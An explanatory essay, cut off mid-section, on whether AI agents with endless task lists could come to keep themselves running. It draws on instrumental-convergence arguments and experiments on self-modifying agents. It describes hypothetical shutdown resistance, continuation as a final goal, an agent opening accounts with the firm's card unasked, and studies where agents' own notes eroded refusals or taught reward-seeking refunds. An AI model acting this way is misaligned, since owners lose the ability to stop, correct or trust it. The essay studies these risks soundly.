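# Could AI agents with open-ended workloads come to maintain themselves?

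## What would count as self-maintaining behaviour in an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking actions through software tools, over many steps. It can open a mailbox, run a program, read the error message, change the program and run it again, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. OpenClaw, an open-source project for running such an agent on one's own computer, tells users that an assistant of this kind "holds credentials, reads mail, and runs commands on real computers". By autumn 2026, several companies offered agents that work on many jobs at once, for as long as the customer keeps the agent, without a person starting each job.

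Self-maintenance is action by an agent that keeps the agent itself able to operate, such as repairing the software around it or making sure that its budget does not run out. One argument is that an agent with a lot of unfinished work would have reason to maintain itself even if nobody had asked it to, because keeping itself running, securing the computing resources it runs on and improving its own way of working would all help the work along. The usual reply is that such behaviour appears only if somebody designs it in, or that it is possible but unlikely in practice.

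That definition takes in some very dull behaviour and some alarming behaviour. Separating them takes a little knowledge of what an agent consists of.

### Model, harness and saved state

The central part of an agent is its model. In current agents this is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It processes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and the companies that run models usually bill by the token. The customer is paying for compute, the processing capacity used to run the model. The model retains nothing between calls. It has only what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time, which must hold the instructions, the history of the job and the output of every tool. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, points out that even a window of a million tokens fills up, and that a model's performance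 gets worse well before the window is full.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it inputs, runs its tools, stores its notes and restarts it. A harness can be very simple. Osmani describes one, which programmers call the Ralph loop, that is just a short script repeating the same steps. It picks the next unfinished task from a list in a file, builds a prompt from the task and the stored notes, calls the agent, runs some tests, adds a line about what happened to a progress file, updates the task list and starts again. The model begins each round with no memory of the last, so the files serve as its memory.

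Two kinds of record matter here. Stored notes are whatever the agent has written down for later use, for example that a supplier only answers in the mornings. Saved state is a record of work in progress, kept outside the model, from which the same agent or another can resume. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a hosted service in which the harness logs all of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Osmani explains that if the machine running the agent fails, a new one reads the log and continues from there.

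It isn't obvious what "itself" refers to when people talk about an agent keeping itself running. There may be no process that runs the whole time. The model is usually a shared service that thousands of other customers also call, and it will remain available whatever happens to this one agent. The parts that last, and that somebody could lose, are the notes and saved state, the schedule that starts the agent, the harness code, the passwords and access keys, and the money to pay for more tokens. An agent that maintained itself would be looking after these parts. A long-running agent is therefore one whose work and stored state last for days or longer, even if the model runs only at intervals.

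### Work that never quite finishes

Suppose a small firm that sells bicycle parts has an agent run its back office. The agent sends invoices and chases unpaid ones, keeps the website up to date, answers suppliers' emails and writes the owner a weekly report. These jobs create work for one another. When a supplier emails about a price rise, the agent has to change the price on the website. It then invoices orders at the new price and includes those invoices in the weekly report. The owner reads the report and asks for a cheaper supplier, so the agent has more emails to send. An agent's task portfolio is the set of tasks it has open at one time, some of which depend on others.

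The portfolio in this example is open-ended, meaning that no state of it counts as finished. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) uses the word similarly, for environments with no fixed end state, no time limit on tasks and no terminal objective. A single task can be open-ended because it recurs (the weekly report), because nobody can complete it (keeping the website accurate) or because it keeps producing new tasks (the supplier emails).

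Much agent work is not like this, and developers take steps to keep it that way. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature for long jobs in which the user names an outcome and the agent continues until it reaches a stopping condition. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, that condition may be success, an interruption or pause by the user, a budget limit, or an obstacle that only the user can clear. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* advises turning open-ended work into a series of checkpoints that the agent can finish and verify. Osmani likewise tells developers to define "done" in writing before the agent starts, partly so that the agent cannot quietly redefine it halfway through.

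The bicycle firm could follow that advice too. "Write the report for this Friday" and "send the March invoices" each have a clear end, although the arrangement as a whole does not, because another report will be due the following Friday. Whether an agent's work is open-ended therefore depends partly on the business and partly on how a person divides the work before handing it over.

The example is close to what companies now sell. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an agent for professionals and small-business owners. Anthropic's examples of its work include checking accounting software for unpaid invoices, preparing the payroll for review, sorting email and routing contracts for signature (International Business Times Australia, *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*). OpenAI had launched its "dots" agents, each with its own cloud computer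 and browser, on 29 September (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). By early December it had opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI suggests using them for jobs such as maintaining software and spotting discrepancies in departmental budgets (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers*).

These products involve a person where mistakes would do the most harm. OpenAI requires the user to approve every purchase a dot makes. Anthropic designed Duet to ask before it sends a message, makes a payment, or signs or deletes anything, and only the user can mark one of its tasks as complete. The agent in the bicycle firm has somewhat more freedom.

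### How agents stay in operation today

AI agents stay in operation mostly because other software maintains them. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers who use its infrastructure, describes an agent as something that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". Agents spend most of their time waiting for things like a test result, a customer's reply or an approval that may take days. An agent hibernates after about two minutes of inactivity and uses no compute until an email, a web request, a call from another program or a scheduled alarm wakes it. The platform then loads the agent's state from a small database and passes it the incoming message or event. On Cloudflare's figures, if ten thousand agents are each active one per cent of the time, only about a hundred are running at any moment.

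A crash or a software update can stop the agent at any point. Everything in the database survives, including the agent's state, its schedules and any checkpoints, but anything held only in working memory is lost, such as timers and half-finished web requests. Cloudflare gives the example of a project-manager agent that lasts for the weeks or months of a project. Every time that agent starts, its code makes sure that it has two schedules, a deadline check at nine each morning and a progress check every half hour. A developer wrote that code, so the agent neither contributes to its own survival here nor needs to.

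Claude Duet also runs on this kind of schedule. Anthropic has it check the user's accounts every few hours because constant checking would use up the user's plan limits much faster, as the company explains in Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*.

Other harnesses leave more to the agent. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), an open-source harness built with MIT and released on 25 August, has no sleeping phase. Its core is a loop that repeatedly prompts a model to choose its next thought based on its past thoughts. A thought may be a line of monologue or a command that the computer runs at once, and messages from people enter the same stream as observations. Each run schedules the next one, and there is no checklist unless the agent makes one. Laude's staff share an agent called Audel, which they report comes up with its own projects. On its first day,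 they say, it sent a colleague an unrequested audit of their eight neglected code branches, then wrote again ten minutes later to correct its count. Because everything in Headlong is a file or a small program, the agent can inspect and change any part of itself, and Audel has been working on its own copy of the Headlong code. Laude advises people to run Headlong in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and to give it an access key with a spending cap.

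Two days after that release, WIRED reported that OpenAI was working on a "persistent mode" for Codex. According to Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*, WIRED found the mode in the public code for the command-line version of Codex. As coded there, the mode would keep the agent working until a user put it to sleep. Other code pointed to a "proactivity" feature that would have the agent create follow-up tasks for itself. OpenAI confirmed that it was experimenting with the mode but said it had no plans to launch it soon, according to Infobae's *OpenAI prepara una IA capaz de trabajar durante horas o días* (2026).

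*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a commentator's reading of the code, gives the most detailed description, and the behaviour it describes is much more limited than "always on" suggests. On this reading, the agent wakes every one to three minutes while a job is active, checks the job's status, acts if needed and goes back to sleep, with longer gaps when progress is slow. Before each sleep it must write down the goal, the recent status, the completion criteria and the time of the next check. It may not decide on its own to end a monitoring task early, so a user who asks it to keep an eye on something has given it a fully open-ended task. The instructions also include a rule that continuing to work on a task does not expand the agent's permissions ("Persistence does not broaden that scope").

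The same commentary suggests a useful way to sort background agents, by who decides when they wake and who decides what they do next. In Cloudflare's example, a developer decides both. With a Codex goal, the agent starts each new round itself, but a person has defined the end point. In persistent mode, the agent decides both. The commentary puts only persistent mode in this last category, which seems wrong. Headlong already belonged there, and more fully, because follow-up work in Codex has to stay close to the task the user set. When an agent chooses its next check-in and writes the notes it will resume from, part of what keeps it going comes from its own output instead of the platform.

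### Four grades

In the bicycle firm example, "an agent that keeps itself going" could mean four different things.

1. Platform restart. The machine that hosts the agent crashes on a Tuesday night, with half the supplier emails unanswered. The platform starts the agent again on another machine and loads the saved state, and the agent carries on. The agent did nothing to bring this about, so strictly it isn't self-maintenance. It is the baseline for the rest.

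2. Assigned upkeep. The owner, or whoever wrote the harness, has told the agent to save its notes before it stops, to check every morning that the backup worked and to send a warning when most of the month's token budget has gone. The agent looks after itself on instruction, in the same way as it sends invoices on instruction.

3. Unasked upkeep. Two weekly reports in a row have come out wrong, because the agent stopped partway through the invoices and lost track of which ones it had sent. Nobody has told it to do anything about this. It writes a script that records each invoice as it goes out, adds a second wake-up at three in the morning in case the first one fails, and moves the routine email to a cheaper model so that the budget will last until the end of the month. It does so because the report depends on the invoices and the invoices depend on the agent. Its own continued running is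 an instrumental goal, something that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else.

4. Continuation as a final goal. The owner sells the firm. The buyer has a different system and closes every one of the agent's tasks. The agent nevertheless goes on making copies of its notes and finding ways to pay for its server. Its running has become a final goal, something that it pursues for its own sake.

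During an ordinary week, an agent that maintains itself unasked so that it can do its tasks would look the same from outside as one that has its own continuation as a final goal. Their behaviour should differ when the tasks end, or when the owner offers to give them to a replacement that does them equally well. An agent that kept itself running only for the tasks should then stop trying to stay in operation. A scheduled wake-up that still runs afterwards may only mean that nobody deleted it, so it isn't enough to show a final goal. To count as having that goal, the agent would have to keep taking new steps to stay in operation, and find others when someone blocked the first ones.

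The line between assigned and unasked upkeep is blurrier and will probably cause more trouble in practice. "Keep the back office running" could reasonably cover repairing a broken script. If the instructions tell an agent to look for useful follow-up work, as the persistent-mode code reportedly does, then any upkeep it finds is already partly assigned. Audel's work on its own code raises the same problem. No one seems to have assigned it, but a harness that prompts a model to follow up whatever looks interesting would produce such projects whether or not they helped Audel keep operating. Upkeep counts as unasked in the sense that matters here only if the repair is linked to the tasks that need it. Reports of a case should therefore include the agent's instructions.

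The agent also does not need to recognise that the thing it repairs is itself. Nachkov and colleagues gave a small language model (Qwen3-4B, with about four billion parameters) tools for reading and writing files, and had it set its own tasks in the folder that held its source code. It correctly answered questions about "the agent" in those files but failed when they asked it about itself, apparently because it did not connect the code with its own operation. Left alone, it wrote small programs such as a calculator and a password generator, and sometimes repeated a task because it had not noted that the task was done. This was a weak model by 2026 standards, so we can infer little from the result about what current agents can recognise. But even a model with that limitation could fix a faulty script in the folder if its task required the script to work. If the script were part of its own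 harness, the model would be maintaining itself without recognising it.

Whether an agent's owner permits an action is separate from which of the four grades the action falls under. The owner might allow all the repairs in the invoice example, and many owners would be glad of them. But an agent with the same reason for acting and the firm's payment card might open a second hosting account without asking. Shutdown resistance, which is action by an agent that prevents or delays its being stopped, doesn't settle the grade either, because an agent might resist in order to get the invoices out or because it aims to continue. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, uses the term "sovereign agent" for a much more extreme case, an agent outside human control that pursues its own survival without limit.

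None of the grades requires consciousness. An agent's final goal is what it keeps working towards when circumstances change and its other reasons for acting no longer apply. This describes the agent's behaviour and leaves open whether it has any experiences. That is easy to forget because engineers use lifelike terms. They say that agents "sleep" and "wake", and the staff at Laude write about Audel's "thoughts" and what it "experiences". These words describe processes starting and stopping, and text accumulating in a log.

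Nobody seriously disputes that platform restarts and assigned upkeep happen, since companies already document both for their customers. People disagree about whether agents will take up unasked upkeep merely because their tasks need it, and whether upkeep that starts as a means could become an end. These claims need separate evidence, because an agent that keeps itself running only to process invoices has no reason yet to continue once someone else takes over that job. Upkeep might become an end through drift, a gradual change in what an agent does or aims at that no one decided on. A developer could also write survival into the instructions as a goal from the start, in which case no such change would be needed.

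## Why would many unfinished tasks give an agent a reason to keep itself running?

By 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in print that an AI system would protect itself for the sake of its task. His example was a chess-playing robot, which is the easiest case to follow because it has one goal and no backlog. Most of the reasoning also applies to an agent with a long list of open tasks.

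### The chess robot and its descendants

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-protection, self-improvement and acquiring resources. The transcript of his short talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the reasoning most plainly. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it was built with neural networks or theorem provers. A chess robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so being turned off scores very low by the robot's own standard. The robot will therefore try to prevent it, even without any fear of death.

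In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reduced the argument to a sentence about chess and being turned off. He mentions exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but dismisses them as irrelevant to most real systems. Working agents often have a milder exception, a goal that can be completed. Once a coding agent meets the stopping condition its user has defined, that goal gives it no reason to keep running.

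The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He derives self-preservation from the single assumption that the agent's goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, an agent that still exists later can make its goal more likely to be achieved, so it has a reason to keep existing even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

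Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that takes willpower to resist. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although doing so serves most people's aims. The bicycle firm's agent is much more like the taxpayer than a frightened animal, because it adds a second wake-up at three in the morning to get the weekly report right.

He also doubts that software would have much reason to preserve any particular copy of itself. Anyone can copy a program exactly or move it to another machine, so keeping the goal intact matters more than keeping one copy running. An agent made up of notes, schedules and a rented model could therefore have little reason to protect the machine it ran on last week.

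Bostrom argues that an agent with a finite goal could still keep working after reaching it. An agent that has made the 32 paperclips it was asked for could count them again, check them against the specification and gather more resources for further checks, since each check makes success very slightly more certain. But it would continue only if it had no better use for the effort. Other waiting tasks would be a better use, so a full task list should make an agent less likely to keep checking finished work.

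More recently, Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has brought the argument to a wide public by explaining it in terms of sub-goals. In One Decision's interview *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, he says that a system with the goal of getting from Britain to North America can derive the goal of getting to an airport. He then mentions a battle robot, whose makers would want to give it goals like not getting wiped out. Only the first example shows a system working out a sub-goal for itself, since the robot's makers assign its survival, just as an owner might tell an agent to back up its notes.

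Elsewhere Hinton claims that the system would also derive the goal of survival. "It's going to create the sub-goal of continuing to exist," he told the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz, as quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that smart systems would very quickly develop two sub-goals, staying alive and getting more control. According to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton said in September 2026 that an AI may act to ensure its own survival so that it can carry out its mission.

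Bostrom's "likely" seems better supported than Hinton's "will". The reasoning shows that an agent of a certain kind has a reason to stay in operation, but that reason may be too weak to act on or outweighed by a stronger one.

### The same argument with a long task list

In his talk, Omohundro briefly discusses systems with more than one goal. A robot that plays both chess and checkers needs a way to weigh one against the other, and he expects it to end up with a single measure of how good an outcome is. An agent with many tasks has to weigh them against each other in the same way.

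Bostrom describes convergence among many possible agents, each with a different goal, but it also happens within a single agent that has many tasks. Invoices, website prices and supplier emails have little in common, but they all need the agent to be running. Repairing the schedule that wakes the agent up therefore helps with every task, including ones nobody has thought of yet, whereas repairing its invoice template helps only with invoices.

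Spelled out, the argument needs five premises.

1. The agent chooses its actions by their effect on its tasks.
2. Results beyond the present session count in that choice.
3. The agent represents its own running as one of the causes of those results.
4. If it stopped, nothing else would do the work equally well.
5. No stronger disposition makes it accept a shutdown.

An agent that meets all five conditions has a reason to keep itself running, and it will act on that reason without being asked whenever upkeep uses fewer resources than it saves. If any condition is missing, the conclusion no longer follows.

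The first premise needs scrutiny for an agent built on a language model. Such an agent may add a backup because it has weighed the consequences for its tasks, or because the text it learned from is full of engineers adding backups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks both are possible. In a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, he describes staying in operation as a stepping stone towards almost any other goal, and adds that imitation may reinforce it because self-preservation is a pervasive theme in human writing. An agent that protected itself only through imitation might do so just as readily with no tasks left, in which case the number of tasks would not explain its behavior.

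Whether an agent considers results beyond the current session depends partly on its harness, the software that runs the model. A model that answers one question and stops has no later work to plan for. If the harness provides a progress file, a task list and an alarm for Friday, the model has future work in its context window, whether or not training made it care about the future. How far ahead it looks also depends a good deal on how the job is worded. An agent told to "run the back office" has a reason to care about next month's invoices that an agent told to "finish what is on the list" lacks.

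The third premise requires little self-knowledge, because an agent can repair its own harness without knowing that the harness is its own. It only has to see that a failed overnight job led to the wrong figures in the report. Bostrom expects agents to notice such connections more often as they become more intelligent.

The agent can often decide whether something else will do its work. Suppose it writes an ordinary program that sends the standard invoices on the first of each month. Once the program works reliably, those invoices no longer depend on the agent, so it has less reason to keep itself running. Supplier emails are harder to hand over because each one needs some judgement. An agent might expect a newer agent to take over the list, which would also weaken its reason to keep running.

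The remaining factor is whether the agent is disposed to accept a shutdown. A person can badly want to finish a job and still go home when the building closes. AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. Omohundro expects a capable system to treat any barrier to its goal as a problem to solve. He thinks that even a built-in revulsion at changing its own code would not hold, since the system could build a proxy to do the work. His argument is persuasive for restraints on a system that still wants its goal without reservation, but less so if a willingness to stop is part of what the system wants.

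Ma reports an example from Hinton in which an agent is asked to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. By the same reasoning, a smart back-office agent would realise that an owner who wants invoices sent also wants to be able to shut the agent down. Hinton takes little comfort from the example, because he thinks that present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they have been given.

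Giving an agent ten tasks instead of one increases the amount of work that stopping it would put at risk, and can mean that some work is always at risk. It doesn't make the agent more goal-directed, more self-aware or less corrigible. The numbers below are invented to illustrate both effects.

### Illustration: how often is the list empty?

Suppose that tasks reach the bicycle firm's agent at random, two a day on average, and that each stays open for five days on average. Most of those five days go on waiting for replies, so the tasks do not hold one another up. In the long run, the number of tasks open at any moment then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent events fall within a period. Its mean is the arrival rate times the average duration:

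2 tasks a day × 5 days = 10 tasks

The probability that exactly *k* tasks are open at a randomly chosen moment is e^−10 × 10^*k* / *k*!. For *k* = 0 this is e^−10, so the chance that the agent has no open tasks is about 1 in 22,000.

When the list empties, it stays empty for half a day on average, until the next task arrives. Since the list is empty only one part in 22,000 of the time, these gaps must come about 11,000 days apart, or roughly thirty years. An agent that was willing to stop only when everything was finished would therefore almost never stop, and an owner who wanted to shut it down without interrupting anything would wait for decades.

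The result depends heavily on how often tasks arrive. With one new task every five days instead of two a day, the mean number of open tasks is 1 and the list is empty 37 per cent of the time. The result depends even more on the owner continuing to supply work. Suppose each open task has the same chance of closing on any given day, however old it is. If the owner sends nothing new for two weeks, the expected number of open tasks drops from 10 to about 0.6, and the chance of an empty list rises to about 54 per cent. So the agent has no natural stopping point because new tasks keep arriving, and a person can stop them without the agent's cooperation, unless the agent creates follow-up tasks for itself.

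Whether an endless task list gives an agent a reason to resist being stopped depends on how much is lost each time it stops. A shop loses little by closing at six with customers still on the street, because they come back in the morning.

### Illustration: when does upkeep pay?

Now suppose that the agent can spend half an hour a week on upkeep, such as testing its backup and checking that its alarms are set, and that this cuts the chance of an interruption in any week from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected saving each week is 0.04 times the hours of work that an interruption would destroy.

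| Situation | Hours lost in an interruption | Expected hours saved per week | Worth half an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, with 4 hours of work at stake | 4 | 0.16 | No |
| Ten such tasks | 40 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Ten such tasks, and each one that stops also costs two others an hour apiece | 60 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Ten tasks, with saved state that limits the loss to 0.1 hours each | 1 | 0.04 | No |

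The break-even point is 12.5 hours of work at stake (0.5 / 0.04). Four independent tasks are enough to pass it, or three if each stoppage spreads to two others. If the agent saved its progress well, it would take more than 125 tasks to pass it.

More tasks make upkeep worthwhile if the same half-hour protects all of them, but it doesn't always. If every task needed its own half-hour, the agent would spend 0.5 hours to save 0.16 each time, and a longer list would waste more time. The argument from many tasks therefore works best for the parts of an agent that all the tasks share, like the schedule, the access keys and the budget.

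The last row of the table is the most important one for developers. The agent has the same ten tasks as before and gives them the same weight, but it has almost no reason to do upkeep because an interruption sets each task back six minutes. Commercial platforms that log every step and restart agents automatically aim for roughly this situation. Unrequested upkeep should be most common where logging or automatic restarts are missing or incomplete. When the bicycle firm's agent writes its script to record invoices, it supplies missing saved state and so has less reason to guard against later interruptions.

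Saved state protects the work only if something later resumes it. If the owner shuts the agent down permanently and nobody takes over, the remaining work on its open tasks goes undone. If the agent was told to run the back office, future tasks go undone too, including 56 in the next four weeks at two a day. So an agent can have a far stronger incentive to avoid a permanent shutdown than a crash, and good backups do little to reduce the incentive to avoid shutdown.

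By avoiding a permanent shutdown, an agent also risks losing more than half an hour a week. An owner who caught it would probably take away all its tasks, and an agent that chooses actions by their effects on its tasks has to account for that. In most ordinary circumstances, it therefore has reason to do as the owner says. This is not very reassuring, however. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal would change its behaviour as soon as cooperation stopped serving that goal.

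### A theorem about keeping options open

Both illustrations start from tasks that need the agent. Some researchers have asked, more abstractly, how likely an agent's goal is to favour staying on if we know nothing about that goal. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved an answer for idealised agents in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

The paper uses a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy would collect more reward over time. The paper defines the power of a state, roughly, as how much reward an agent could collect from there on average across many reward functions.

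Suppose one action leads to a certain set of possible futures, and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the first, with the same structure but different states. Any reward function can be reshuffled by changing which states get which rewards. According to the theorem, across all possible reshufflings, the action with more futures is optimal at least as often as the other.

A simple example shows why this bears on shutdown. Once an agent is turned off, it stays in a single state, "off", forever. While it is on, it can move to any of three other states and remain there. If the agent is very patient, only the state where it ends up matters. If four different rewards are assigned to these states at random, "off" gets the highest reward one time in four. In the other three cases, the optimal policy avoids being turned off. With ten other states instead of three, it does so ten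 times in eleven.

The theorem is proven, but only under strict conditions. The environment must be finite and fully observable to the agent, with the right symmetry between options. The agent must follow an optimal policy, which no practical system does for any problem of interest. The results on avoiding shutdown also require an agent that gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. Even under these conditions, the theorem describes a tendency across reward functions, and any particular reward function may favor the opposite behavior.

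At the bicycle firm, events continue after somebody stops the agent, whereas the toy case treats "off" as one state. The owner may send the invoices by hand, buy different software or waive what the customers owe. If the agent's goal concerns the invoices, being off covers many outcomes, some of them good, so counting states favours staying on less clearly. The agent's reason to stay on depends, again, on whether anything else would do the work.

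Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, has since warned against using it to predict the behaviour of trained models. He gave the reason in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Training strengthens whatever internal computations happened to lead to reward, rather than giving the model the goal of maximising reward, so the resulting system may have quite different habits and aims. A theorem about the best possible policy is therefore weak evidence about the policy that training finds. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*, also from 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced the requirement of optimality with a looser condition, that changing some parameter of the decision-maker could redirect it towards many different outcomes. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's language-model agents meet this condition and how that affects their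 response to shutdown.

### Random desires and real tasks

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine the convergence thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*. He asks which choices instrumental rationality would favour for an agent whose desires were picked at random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's present desires, and choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation, and concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

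An agent with desires picked at random might have no reason to preserve itself, because those desires could be about anything. Many would concern things the agent cannot affect, and others would be better satisfied if it were gone. Omohundro's chess robot seems compelling because he chose a goal that happens to need a player.

But the people who give agents their tasks make the same kind of choice, and that is the best reply to Gallow. They don't choose tasks at random. A firm that gives an agent invoices to chase wants them chased next month as well as this month, and it has picked the agent to do it. Staying in operation helps with almost all work of this kind. The portfolio argument starts from these tasks, so a result about randomly selected desires does little to weaken it. Gallow's third bias even gives the argument some support, since an agent that is off has no later choices.

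However, the same reply also gives a reason to doubt that an agent would keep itself running. If the goals that people actually select matter, then so do the other things they select, and developers also train their models to accept correction. Pointing to real tasks makes it much more plausible that an agent has to keep running to do its work, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks a stronger disposition to stop when told.

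In the LessWrong post *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues more broadly that the concept has always been too murky to make meaningful predictions, and that on its most charitable reading it predicts AI behaviour poorly. Gallow, too, thinks the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair". The complaint has some force against a thesis about a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, because such a thesis is compatible with almost any observation. The task-list version makes more specific predictions. If it is right, agents should do more upkeep that nobody asked for as their lists grow and their tasks come to depend on one another. They should do less when they get reliable saved state, and should mostly stop when somebody else takes over the work.

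## Could an agent that improves its own processes drift towards maintaining itself?

An agent with a long list of open tasks has a reason to improve its methods, as well as to stay in operation, because it will need the same methods again. Suppose that the bicycle firm's agent regularly compares suppliers' price lists with the website. It could spend three hours writing a script that saves ten minutes on each comparison, and it would recover that time after 18 comparisons. An agent with only five price lists to compare would save just 50 minutes, so it should do the comparisons by hand. An agent that does two comparisons a day would recover the three hours in nine days and be about 119 hours ahead after a year.

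Improvements can also make further improvements quicker. If the agent keeps a stock of tested code that cuts the time to write a script to two hours, the next script makes up for that time after 12 uses, and some scripts that were not worth writing before become worthwhile. Improvements like these stop making sense as a job's end date approaches, but open-ended work has no end date.

The calculation assumes that somebody is still using the script on the ninth day. If the owner replaces the agent after a week, its 14 uses have saved 140 minutes and the firm is 40 minutes worse off. An agent that invests in its methods therefore has more to lose if the work stops. But a replacement could use the same script if the agent left it in a shared folder with a note on how it works, so the agent has a stronger reason to protect the script than to protect itself. That changes if the improvement consists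 of shorthand and habits that only this agent's harness can use, because the firm would then lose the investment when it replaced the agent.

### What an agent can change without retraining

Retraining a model changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. An agent that rents a model through an online service usually can't change them, but it can change its notes, standing instructions, tools, schedule and harness code if it has permission to edit the files that hold them. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) separates changes to what the model reads, such as instructions and stored experience, from changes to code that runs. With both kinds of change, the agent keeps the same model, which avoids the cost of retraining, and people can compare the old and new versions directly.

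Notes are the easiest thing for an agent to change. Nachkov and colleagues gave their small self-directed agent a memory file it could write to at any time. The agent proposed the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record each task along with its actions and their outcome. When a user steered it towards more original tasks, it adjusted in the next run, but the effect soon wore off because it never wrote the advice down.

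More capable agents can pick up bad habits from their own notes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an agent built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard collection of real software bugs for three rounds, writing notes on strategy as it went. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests in a separate test of harmful coding before this work, and 54.4 per cent afterwards with its notes in the context window. Telling it to treat the notes only as reference material raised this to 66.9 per cent.

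The same researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service, testing the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and then concluded that granting refunds was the way to earn high ratings.

Standing instructions often include a file that describes the agent's role and manner, which the harness loads at the start of every session. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring such a file undoes the effects of changing it. Tallam replaced a cautious self-description with a decisive one, let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the cautious file while keeping the memories. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed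 the decisive style. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change and fell to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained.

This was a small experiment with five tasks and one family of models. The memories also recorded what users had wanted, so an agent that kept giving quick answers may just have been following their wishes. Much of the change survived again in Tallam's follow-up, which used models from two companies. But no condition in the follow-up both restored the file and emptied the memory. Tallam acknowledges that the result might show only that any extra text in the context window changes the answers.

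When agents reuse tools they wrote themselves, they can repeat the mistakes in them. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks, in which a tool written for a harmless first task could be dangerous in the second. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time. A new tool can also give an agent abilities its designers never meant it to have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that writes itself a tool for sending bulk email.

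*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of an agent changing its own harness code. The test started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, a program picked an agent from an archive and gave it the logs of its own performance on coding problems. The agent proposed an improvement to itself and wrote the code for it, and the program tested the new version. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same.

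The share of software bugs that the best agent could fix rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The improvements were changes a programmer might make, such as having the agent edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or make several attempts and choose the best. The changes also helped when the agents used a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original agent scored 19 per cent with it and the improved one 59.5 per cent. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, the gains tapered off quickly, which suggests the agents were getting better at modifying agents as well as at fixing bugs.

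One of those improvements can have a harmful side effect that is easy to miss. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to optimise an agent's workflow for coding problems, and the resulting workflow also made several attempts and selected among them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, which could do more damage when the request was harmful.

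Some other systems leave less of the process fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the rules for choosing which agent to modify next and which to keep, and the agents could not edit them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable.

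None of the experiments above tested agents that schedule their own next run, although Laude Institute's Headlong and OpenAI's experimental persistent mode for Codex both allow this. That is a serious gap, because the schedule has a more direct effect than any other part on whether the agent continues.

### Drift by retention

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept a new agent only if its code ran and it could still edit code, because an agent that had lost those abilities could make no further changes. After 80 rounds, every agent in the archive could therefore still make changes, and this would have been true even if all the earlier changes had been random.

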